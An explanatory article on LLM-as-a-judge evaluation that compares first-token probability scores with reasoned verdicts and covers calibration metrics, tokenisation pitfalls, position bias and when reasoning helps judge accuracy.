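# When a judge model's snap score and its reasoned verdict disagree

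## The two signals a judge model gives

A judge model is a language model that grades, compares or classifies text, usually text that another language model wrote. It gives at least two signals. The snap score is a number calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts when it has to answer at once. The reasoned verdict is the one it writes after reasoning in words. The two often agree. When they don't, the user has to choose which to act on, and the choice depends on what each signal measures.

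RAND's stated reason for turning to judge models is that expert human graders are slow and expensive. A language model often does the scoring, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which is written for outside evaluators who assess AI models for governments and businesses. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) lists content moderation, recruitment, summarisation and scientific peer review among the production uses of judge models. At the job site Indeed, where Qi, Dantsev and Sun work, a judge checks such things as whether a source document supports a generated claim that a candidate has five years of Python experience. Developers also use judges' verdicts in training, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names learning from AI feedback as one application of judges that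 compare answers.

A scoring judge, one of three common kinds, sees one answer and returns a rating. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, the judge is instructed to return a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Such ratings mean little apart from their scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same responses on thirteen numerical scales. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of the ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale.

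A comparing judge sees two answers and names the better one. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) runs every comparison in both orders and combines the results. Less often, a judge ranks a whole list. A classifying judge returns one of two labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", "pass" or "fail". *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small classifying judge that decides whether each step of a process can proceed. It writes a rationale and then a verdict on one of six yes-or-no criteria.

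### From logits to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. With a temperature T, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write it, the probability of token i is

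pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a judge must answer "A" or "B", the logits are 12.0 for "A" and 9.8 for "B", and every other token sits so low that it hardly counts. Only the gap of 2.2 matters. At T = 1 it gives exp(2.2) ≈ 9.0 parts for "A" against 1 part for "B", so "A" gets 0.90. At T = 2 the same logits give 0.75, and at T = 0.5 they give 0.99. Two scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same temperature, usually 1. Commercial services tend to return the logarithm of the probability, the "logprob"; a logprob of −0.105 is a probability of 0.90.

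In practice the other tokens do count. The judge may put 0.50 on "A", 0.04 on "A" with a space before it, 0.06 on "B", and the remaining 0.40 on words that would open a sentence of explanation. The usual remedy is to add up the spellings of each verdict and rescale. For a yes-or-no judge, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define the score as

p(YES) = q(YES) / [q(YES) + q(NO)]

where q is the total probability on all tokens that spell the verdict. In the example, A gets 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. The unscaled figure is 0.54, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats the two as separate definitions of confidence. A rescaled 0.90 looks the same whether the verdict tokens held 60% of the probability or 2% of it.

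With a rating scale, the score can be either the mode or the mean of the judge's probability distribution over ratings. The mode is the most likely rating, which is what the judge's text shows if the model always writes its most likely token. The mean is the average rating, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a probability of 0.05 for a rating of 2, 0.50 for 3, 0.40 for 4 and 0.05 for 5. The mode is 3 and the mean is 3.45. For a second answer, the probabilities are 0.30 for 2, 0.55 for 3 and 0.15 for 4, so the mode is again 3 but the mean is 2.85. The two answers are tied if scored by the mode, but the first ranks higher if scored by the mean.

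The weighted average entered judging with G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built for grading summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominates a judge's ratings, and that whole-number ratings produce many ties. Their remedy was the sum

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

over the permitted ratings sᵢ. The gain in their own tests was small. With GPT-4 as judge, the rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.514 with the weighting and 0.502 without. Wang and colleagues later made a broader comparison, in which the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain most of the gap. When Wang and colleagues had the small model Llama-3.1-8B score answers one at a time, the mode tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean still favoured the right answer often enough to score 69%.

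The formula is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it with the probabilities rescaled over the rating tokens. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it on a scale of 0 to 100 to grade how far a model's responses respect human values. On that scale, a 60% probability on a rating of 30 and a 40% probability on a rating of 40 give a score of 34.

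A G-Eval score is a snap score, because the judge model doesn't reason about the particular answer before scoring it. Liu and colleagues do say that G-Eval uses a "chain of thought", which usually means reasoning a model writes before its answer. But they use the phrase for a list of generic evaluation steps, which the model generates from the task description before it sees any text to grade. The model then fills in a form with "scores ONLY". GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities, so for the GPT-4 version Liu and colleagues estimated them by drawing 20 ratings per text and counting how often each score appeared, which can resolve a probability only in steps of 0.05.

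### Four readings of one judgment

Here is an invented case, to which later sections return. A user asks a judge which of two answers, A or B, is better. Made to reply at once, the judge puts 0.90 on A. Allowed to reason, it arrives at a point where it puts 0.03 on A, writes "B", and states that it is 95% confident. That makes four readings:

| Reading | How to get it | Value in the case | What it would have the user do |
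|---|---|---|---|
| Snap score | Make the judge answer at once; read the probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.90 on A | Pick A; expect to be wrong one time in ten |
| Post-reasoning score | Let the judge reason; read the same two probabilities just before the verdict | 0.03 on A, so 0.97 on B | Pick B; expect to be wrong three times in a hundred |
| Reasoned verdict | Read the verdict the judge writes | "B" | Pick B, with no hint of how sure to be |
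| Stated confidence | Ask the judge to write its confidence as a number | 95% | Pick B; expect to be wrong one time in twenty |

The error rates in the last column assume that each number is accurate, which nobody should do before testing it. The two readings also lead to different actions if the user sends every comparison under 0.95 to a human reader, because only the snap score falls below that threshold.

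The easiest mistake is to treat the top two rows as one thing, because both come from logits. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, obtain both by what they call a single "logit-based approach". For the snap score they append the opening of a machine-readable answer to the prompt, up to the point where the label must follow, and read the logits of the two labels. For the post-reasoning score they let the model finish its reasoning, append the same opening and read the same two logits. The softmax is identical and so are the tokens. What has changed is the text in front of them:

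snap score = P(A | question, answers)

post-reasoning score = P(A | question, answers, reasoning)

The judge now writes hundreds of words of reasoning before its verdict, and that reasoning can change the probability substantially. Chegini and colleagues measured this in one real case, where the input was harmless, by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. It started at 9% and ended at 99%.

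In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for models that answer questions and write out their confidence. Confidence stated before reasoning can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem on a typical attempt, while confidence stated afterwards can estimate whether its particular answer is right. They conclude that the two estimates need not agree, and train each against a different target.

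A snap score of 0.90 and a post-reasoning score of 0.03 therefore do not strictly contradict each other. If a judge's probabilities were perfectly coherent, its snap score would equal the average of its post-reasoning scores over all the reasoning it might have written. For example, if nine chains of thought end at 0.997 on A and one ends at 0.03, the average is 0.90, and the user may have sampled the one that ends at 0.03. Real language models may not be coherent in this way, and the two prompts also differ in wording, but the possibility is one reason to sample more than once. Zhang and colleagues do this for a trained judge of mathematical solutions, averaging the probability of "Yes" over 32 chains of thought.

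The post-reasoning score also carries less information than its precision suggests. The judge has usually stated its conclusion in prose before it reaches the verdict token. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured the probability of the verdict token in 279 responses from a fact-checking judge that reasons first, and found a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. Xu writes that the token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". A high post-reasoning score may therefore mean only that the judge copied its own conclusion correctly.

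Stated confidence is different again, since the judge writes it as ordinary text. It seems to come from an assessment made after the answer is finished, rather than from looking up the answer's token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests this by altering a model's internal activity. Alterations at the position that produces the answer did not change the stated confidence, but the same alterations just after the answer changed it substantially. The literature uses its terms loosely. In the survey of earlier work in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), "token confidence" covers the probability of a single token as well as several measures of a whole sequence's likelihood.

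In the running case, three of the four readings favour B, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The post-reasoning score, the verdict and the stated confidence all depend on the same chain of thought, so an error in its second sentence would have skewed all three.

A user may not be able to get every reading. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models returned no logprobs, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned none with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning off, so a user can get a snap score and a reasoned verdict from the same model, but not a post-reasoning score.

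### Measuring whether a signal is any good

To compare the readings, a user needs cases with known answers and a confidence for each verdict. For a choice between two options, the confidence is the higher of the two probabilities, so a probability of 0.03 on A means a confidence of 0.97 in B.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are right. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.90 and 78 are right, it is overconfident by 0.12. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to all levels of confidence by sorting the verdicts into bins, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose 60 verdicts carry a confidence of 0.90 and 45 of them are right (0.75), while 40 carry 0.60 and 26 are right (0.65). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Finlay and colleagues point out that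 a low ECE can mislead. The judge in this example is right 71 times in 100. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would be zero, but the user would learn nothing about which verdicts to doubt.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In the running case, if B is the better answer, the snap score's 0.90 on A scores 0.90² = 0.81 and the post-reasoning score's 0.97 on B scores 0.03² = 0.0009. If A is better, they score 0.01 and 0.94. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A judge that raises its confidence in a verdict from 0.90 to 0.97 lowers its expected Brier score only if such verdicts are right more than 93.5% of the time. Some papers on judges call the Brier score mean squared error.

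AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it, though it could ruin the calibration. For example, suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, the same confidence in one and the lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Confidences assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

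AUROC has a weakness that matters to anyone with a limited budget for checking. Suppose the user sends the least confident verdicts to a human reader. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC is tied to the share of errors this catches, averaged over every possible budget from checking nothing to checking everything:

average share caught = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

where e is the proportion of answers that are wrong. A budget of 80% weighs as much in that average as a budget of 5%, though few users can afford the former. In one of their tests, on grade-school mathematics, AUROC could not establish a difference between a judge's token score and a classifier trained on the judge's internal activity. With a budget for checking 5% of the answers, the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

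Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids the averaging by fixing one operating point in advance. It suits detectors, where false alarms have consequences. Suppose there are 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, and a user will tolerate false alarms on 1% of the safe ones. The user sets the threshold so that at most 10 safe messages score above it, then counts the unsafe messages above it. If there are 40, recall at 1% false positives is 40%. But if 30 of the safe messages and 95 of the unsafe ones share the top score of 1.00, any threshold that flags one of them flags them all. That would exceed the limit of 10 false alarms, so the user must flag nothing, and recall is zero. Such ties are a particular risk for post-reasoning scores, since reasoning tends to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

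## Checking that the disagreement is real

In the running example, the snap score puts 0.90 on A and the reasoned verdict is B. Before deciding which to believe, the user needs to check that the 0.90 measures a preference for A and that the verdict would still be B on a second run. Several ordinary faults can make the two appear to disagree when they don't. A few test prompts or extra calls to the judge will reveal most of these faults, and only one requires cases with known answers.

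### The token may not be the judge's answer

A snap score comes from the first token of the reply, on the assumption that this token will be the verdict. Suppose the judge would have replied, "A close reading shows that B is better". The first token is "A", so the scoring software records a confident vote for A. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, call this misinterpretation. They call the other common fault misalignment, where the reply would open with a word that isn't a verdict, such as the "I" in "I believe the answer is A".

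*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability with the answer the model went on to write, for six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the mismatch ranged from 51.4% for the same model down to 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b. Some replies opened with "Sure" instead of an option letter, and others were refusals. Including a sample answer in the prompt could increase the mismatch. When the sample was "C", C had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

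Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that shuffling the options changed a model's written answer less than its first-token answer, at least in models where the two often differed. In Gemma-7b, they differed 56.8% of the time, and the model scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer. In Mistral-7b, they differed 10.2% of the time, and the scores were nearly equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%.

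Those models are old, but the fault persists, and judges are especially prone to it because their prompts quote the material to be judged. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that quote a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then request a forecast of how many readers in a hundred would get the question right, chosen from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most likely first token from Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3-4B was an answer letter. In one case the model's full reply was "A", then "50" on a new line. It had answered the quoted question before giving its forecast, but the scorer looked for the forecast in the first position.

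The same layout occurs in OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation toolkit with 131 configurations in which a language model grades answers. In 27 of them, the prompt quotes a question with lettered options, and the software takes the first "A" or "B" in the reply as the grade, with A for correct and B for incorrect. Guo and colleagues ran one of these with Llama-3-8B as judge and varied the letter of the right option. The judge gave the wrong grade 44 times in 500 when the right option had the same letter as the wrong grade, but only once when the right option was C or D. In the standard order, all 1,000 replies passed as valid grades, so counting unreadable replies would not have revealed any errors.

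To find the fault, the user can let the judge keep writing from the scored position in a few dozen cases and read the result. The best-tested remedy is prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the judge's reply for it, such as "The better answer is". Cappelletti and colleagues tried a similar opening on eight models, and each model's average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). In the forecasting test, prefilling raised the average AUROC of three Qwen3 models from 0.49 to 0.62. Putting markers around the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it worked much less well. With that method, Qwen3-4B still put most of its probability on tokens other than the forecasts for 43 of 64 prompts, compared with two with prefilling.

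A reading can still be poor after it is repaired. The prefilled forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

### The verdict tokens may hold little of the probability

A rescaled score hides how much probability the model put on the verdict tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore add up the unscaled probability on the first tokens of all permitted answers. They call this sum the option mass and treat a median below 0.5 as a failure. In their forecasting test, the median for Qwen3-4B was about 10⁻¹⁵, which could not be seen from the rescaled scores. All nine models they tested with this prompt had medians below 0.5, and prefilling raised all nine above it.

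Their study of lm-polygraph, a library for estimating a model's uncertainty, shows what goes wrong if the user doesn't rescale. One of its methods has the model say whether its own earlier answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and then records the log of the probability of "True". But the model is usually about to write "(A" or some other letter. Let M be the total probability on "True" and "False", and R the share of M that falls on "True". Then

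log P(True) = log M + log R

Only R concerns whether the answer is true. On MMLU questions with Qwen3-4B, R separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.674. M happened to be smaller for right answers, with an AUROC of 0.353, and it lowered the combined score's AUROC to 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

A rescaled score can still be useful when the option mass is tiny. On trivia questions, the rescaled "True" score averaged an AUROC of 0.860 over three Qwen3 models, although "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the probability in the median case. Prefilling and reading the labels "A" and "B" gave 0.868. In the forecasting test, however, the rescaled score was no better than chance without prefilling. A low option mass is a reason to distrust a snap score, but checking whether the score still ranks answers correctly requires labelled cases.

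The snap score and the reasoned verdict can appear to disagree because of a single space. "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens, and which one gets read depends on the software. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two in 15 models, using prompts that end in "Answer:". Reading the token with the space usually gave higher accuracy, by over 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on one benchmark. It also cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU from 7.4% to 1.7%. The choice of token changed which model ranked first on MMLU.

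When Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions immediately, correct spacing raised accuracy by 2.5 points. When it reasoned step by step first, the gain was only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A spacing error can therefore make the two results disagree by corrupting the snap score while barely affecting the reasoned verdict.

No single rule about spaces fits every prompt. Guo and colleagues tested the comparison prompt of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. With Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the probability was on the labels without a space. The G-Eval prompt needed the space, which raised the option mass from 0.00001 to 0.994. But in all seven models tested, the space was then a separate token shared by all five ratings, so every rating got the same first-token score. It is safest to tokenise each verdict as a continuation of the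 complete prompt, check that the first tokens differ, and only then add up their probabilities. The user has to repeat this after any change to the prompt.

### Mode and mean can rank two answers differently

A judge that gives ratings can appear to contradict itself when the user has only summarised its ratings in two ways. Suppose the judge rates answers X and Y out of 10. For X it puts 0.45 on a rating of 8, 0.30 on 4 and 0.25 on 3. For Y it puts 0.60 on 7 and 0.40 on 6. The modes are 8 and 7, so X wins. The means are

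X: 0.45 × 8 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.55

Y: 0.60 × 7 + 0.40 × 6 = 6.60

so Y wins. The judge thinks that X is either very good or quite bad, with slightly more weight on bad. If it drew one rating for each answer at random from these distributions, Y would come out ahead 55% of the time.

If the user computes the snap score as a mean but takes the reasoned verdict from the whole number the judge writes, which is usually the mode, the two could favor different answers even if reasoning changed nothing. The user should therefore apply the same summary to both, preferably the mean, which outperformed the mode in tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi.

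The mode's weakness is that it often ties. Where the whole-number methods did not tie, they were about as accurate as the mean. A finer scale did not reduce the mode's ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from 9 ratings to 99, GPT-4o's mode tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, while ties between rounded means fell from 16% to 3%. If a user counts every tie on one side and clear preference on the other as a disagreement, many of those disagreements will therefore be due to rounding.

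Ratings also disagree with direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B rate answers on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The ratings and the comparison didn't match in 23.3% of pairs, counting cases where only one of them was a tie. Using a 100-point scale with probability-weighted averages, and a method of breaking ties in the comparisons, reduced this to 14.9%. So if the snap score is a rating and the reasoned verdict is a comparison, we should expect some disagreement regardless of what the reasoning contributes. Both should come from the same task and scale.

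### Order and chance may explain the flip

In the running case, the judge put 0.90 on A when A came first. To find out how much of that is due to position, the user swaps the answers and reads the snap score again. If the judge now puts 0.30 on A, the average over both orders is 0.60, which is only a weak preference for A. If it puts 0.05 on A, the average is 0.475, which leans towards B, so the snap score no longer conflicts with the reasoned verdict.

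Averaging the probabilities works better than comparing the two verdicts. In the example with 0.30, the verdicts are A in one order and B in the other, which counts as a tie even though the judge gave A a higher probability in the first order than it gave B in the second. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned and then chose between "better", "tied" and "worse". Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the two distributions first and then took the most likely verdict. However, the squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because the second method picks a firm winner in cases where the judge was inconsistent. Keeping the averaged probability as well as the winner avoids most of this increase.

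The reasoned verdict needs the same swap, because Wang, Zhang and Choi found severe position bias more often when judges reasoned than when they didn't.

The disagreement may also be due to chance, which affects the reasoned verdict more than the snap score. The snap score is calculated from the logits and is practically the same each time. A reasoned verdict is usually one random draw, since each token of the reasoning is sampled and an early choice of word can change the rest of the argument. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdict repeatable, but the single line of reasoning it produces may not be typical. OpenAI's current models don't offer this option while reasoning is on, and the company's guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting in that case.

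The remedy is to run the reasoning judge several times in each order and count the verdicts. A 3–2 split in five runs is almost no evidence of a preference, because a judge with no preference can't split five runs more evenly. In ten runs, such a judge would split 8–2 or more unevenly 11% of the time, and 9–1 or more unevenly 2% of the time. If nine of the ten verdicts are for B, and the snap score still favours A after the swap, the disagreement is very unlikely to be sampling noise. If only six are for B, the reasoning judge is uncertain and doesn't really conflict with the snap score.

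### The probability may carry no information

A snap score or post-reasoning score can pass all the checks above and still be useless as a measure of confidence. The clearest sign is saturation, where nearly every value is close to 1. Qi and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1-mini when the judge wrote its analysis and verdict in JSON, a standard format in automated evaluation. On three public benchmarks of fact-checking and summary checking, 99.4% to 100% of the verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999.

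The judge's probabilities were saturated, and their order was useless too. The AUROC was 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511 on the three benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Saturation alone would not ruin the ranking, because 0.99999 is still higher than 0.9995. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, 95% of the judge's errors had a probability above 0.999. Rescaling methods that fit a curve to labelled cases can't help when the values contain no usable signal.

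With three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the signal was worse than chance. The AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 over six combinations of model and benchmark, and in four of the six, wrong verdicts had a higher average log-probability than right ones. Inverting the score would be risky without labelled cases from the user's own task. It would raise an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.68 but one of 0.49 only to 0.51, and both extremes came from the same family of models.

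In both experiments the judge wrote an analysis that led up to its verdict, so the scores are post-reasoning scores. They are consistent with Xu's finding that the verdict token mostly copies a conclusion already written down. A snap score from the same judge might be more informative, but the user would have to measure it.

Saturation isn't universal either. On the checks that Indeed runs in production, the same GPT-4.1-mini had verdict-token AUROCs ranging from 0.60 for exaggerated promises to 0.995 for grammar. Some of the high figures are based on very few errors. On one check with an AUROC of 0.912, the judge was right 98.7% of the time, with about six mistakes in 476 cases. Still, the AUROCs vary so much between checks that a user can't assume a result from one task will hold for another, even with the same model.

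The test is to plot the probabilities for a few hundred labelled cases and compute the AUROC. The sample needs enough wrong verdicts for the AUROC to be reliable. If the probabilities are saturated, the user can try reading the snap score outside JSON and before any reasoning. Changing other wording in the prompt also affects token confidence, as a later section describes. If no version of the score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, it should not count in a disagreement. The user would have to rely instead on agreement between repeated runs or confidence drawn from the text of the reasoning.

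### The logits may be unavailable

As of late 2026, OpenAI's newest models offer less access to probabilities than GPT-4o did. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning with fables, reports that GPT-4o's interface returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none", and some models in the family don't offer "none".

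| Judge model | Snap score from log-probabilities | Post-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No; reasoning can't be switched off | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with reasoning effort "none" | Not with built-in reasoning |
| Claude models, as of March 2026 | No | No |
| Open-weight models run on the user's own machines | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Claude comes from Qi and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's documentation. For Google's Gemini, *MORABLES* found no log-probabilities in Gemini Flash 2.0, but that model is too old to show what current Gemini models offer. Providers change these settings between versions, so only the documentation for the exact model is reliable.

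If a model's reasoning level can be set to "none", the user can partly work around the missing post-reasoning score. The user turns off the built-in reasoning, asks the judge to explain itself in its visible reply before giving a verdict, and reads the score at the verdict token. Wang, Zhang and Choi did this with GPT-4o. However, this score reflects the judge's view after a short written explanation, and the model's built-in reasoning might have led to a different verdict.

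When log-probabilities are unavailable but reasoning can be switched off, the user can estimate the snap score from repeated direct verdicts, much as the GPT-4 version of G-Eval used sampled ratings. The user asks for a bare verdict many times at a temperature of 1, half in each order, and takes the share of verdicts for A. At that temperature the judge samples its tokens from the hidden probabilities, so the share is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the reply is "A". The user also sees the text of each reply, including any preamble or refusal.

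The estimate is coarse. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true probability and n the number of draws. For p = 0.90, this is 0.067 with 20 draws and 0.03 with 100. High probabilities are the hardest to tell apart: 20 draws will all agree 54% of the time if the true value is 0.97, and 12% of the time if it is 0.90. Repetition can show which way the judge leans, but it can't show whether a confidence of 0.97 deserves to be 0.99.

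Most of the cost of repeating a direct verdict comes from the input, which the judge has to process each time. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens, a direct verdict has 5, a reasoned reply has 500, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Twenty direct verdicts then cost about 20 times as much as one snap score and nine times as much as one reasoned verdict. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the gap.

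Another option is to repeat the reasoned verdict, and some evidence suggests this works better than using a saturated probability. Qi and colleagues tested a method that samples five chains of thought and uses their agreement as confidence. Its AUROC was 0.652 on summaries and 0.582 on fact-checking, compared with 0.371 and 0.523 for the verdict token, but it took five times the compute of a single call. Agreement measures how stable the reasoned verdict is, so it can't replace the snap score.

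With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a user can repeat only the reasoned verdict, because these models do some hidden reasoning even when asked for an immediate one. A user who wants a snap score for comparison must get it from a different model, and any disagreement may then come from the difference between the two models rather than from the reasoning.

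## When reasoning makes a judge more accurate and when it makes it less

Suppose the conflict in the running case survives the checks described so far. The snap score still favours A after the user averages both orders, and nine out of ten reasoned verdicts go to B. Published experiments rarely show directly how likely B is to be right. They report how often a judge is right over a whole test, with and without reasoning, and the two verdicts usually agree on most items. A little algebra can convert those averages into accuracy on the disputed items.

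### From average accuracy to odds

Take a test on which every verdict is A or B, with no ties. The two verdicts differ on a share d of the items, and on each of those exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of disputed items on which the reasoned verdict is the right one, and let a be the share of all items on which the verdicts agree and are right. Then

accuracy with reasoning = a + dq

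accuracy without reasoning = a + d(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a. If D is the accuracy advantage of reasoning, this leaves D = d(2q − 1), and therefore

q = 1/2 + D/(2d)

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a judge with its reasoning mode off and on. The model's accuracy was 82.20% with the mode off and 87.86% with it on, so D is 5.66 points. If we assume for illustration that the two modes disagree on 15% of the items, then q = 0.5 + 0.0566/0.30, so the reasoned verdict is right in about 69% of disputes. Its advantage is larger in those cases than across the whole test, but a user who always sided with it would still be wrong in nearly a third of disputes.

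The odds depend on d as much as on D. If the modes disagreed on 10% of the items, q would be 78%, and at 25% it would be 61%. The two accuracies set a ceiling on d, because every dispute contains one wrong verdict. It can't exceed the two error rates added together, which here is 17.80% + 12.14% = 29.94%. At that ceiling q is at its lowest, and the formula reduces to

lowest q = error rate without reasoning / (sum of the two error rates)

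For Qwen3-8B this is 17.80/29.94, or 59%, so a user can conclude from the two accuracies alone that the reasoned verdict is right in at least 59% of disagreements on that test. The true figure is probably higher, because two modes of one model tend to fail on the same hard items, which keeps d well below its maximum.

Measured values of d are scarce. *Reasoning Is Not Free* plots how often the two modes agree, and the gain available from picking the better verdict in each dispute shrinks as the models get larger. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives a precise figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs with moderate and with long reasoning, using about 2,400 and 10,400 tokens respectively. Ten verdicts differed, so d was 5%. Five of the changes were corrections and five were new errors, so q was one half. Agreement with the reference grades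 was 84.0% at both levels, so D was zero.

A user can measure d without labels by running the judge both ways on a few hundred items, but D requires known answers. With ties or more than two possible verdicts, the snap score and the reasoned verdict can both be wrong on a disputed item, so the formula no longer gives q. D/d then equals the share of disputed items on which the reasoned verdict is right minus the share on which the snap score is right.

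The formula also averages over all disputes, including those in which the snap score was only 0.55. If the score carries any information, a snap score of 0.90 should be right more often than that average, and a later section shows how to account for this.

### What long reasoning adds

The largest gains in accuracy come from models trained to reason at length. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They ran every pair in both orders and used the same prompt with thinking mode off and on. Turning thinking on raised the average accuracy of the largest model, the 4B, by 10.5 points over the four categories. The last column here applies the formula for the lowest q to their results.

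| RewardBench category | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Disputes the reasoned verdict wins, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 56% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 65% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 56% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 85% |

If the running case were a dispute over code, B would very likely be the right choice, but if it were over whether a model should have refused a request, the reasoned verdict might be only slightly more accurate than chance.

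Thinking did not make up for a judge's lack of ability. It raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 51.5% to 70.3% in maths and code, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% in Chat Hard and from 47.8% to 48.1% in Safety, both still below chance.

Safety was also the category where a method that takes less compute did better. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4B model a written rubric and left thinking off, it reached 95.3% accuracy, against 87.7% with thinking. The 1.7B model also did better with the rubric, at 84.5% against 71.7%, but the 0.6B model did not. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, because judging a refusal means applying a policy, and their rubric spells out that policy, including what counts as a proper refusal and when a refusal is excessive. When those two versions of the 4B judge disagree, the formula gives the opposite result, with the verdict reached without thinking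 correct at least 73% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar division on three benchmarks with models of up to 8B parameters. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, while the gains in safety and knowledge questions were small and sometimes negative. In another model family, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3% and a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 79.9%. The two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

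Reasoning helps newer small models on the same kinds of task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B with thinking on scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs with checkable answers. This matched the much larger GPT-5.6, which ran without reasoning, and was 15.7 points higher than Kev-4B, a judge of the same size that used a checklist and gave its verdict without reasoning. The two small models did not differ significantly on LLMBar, which tests whether judges detect answers that don't follow instructions.

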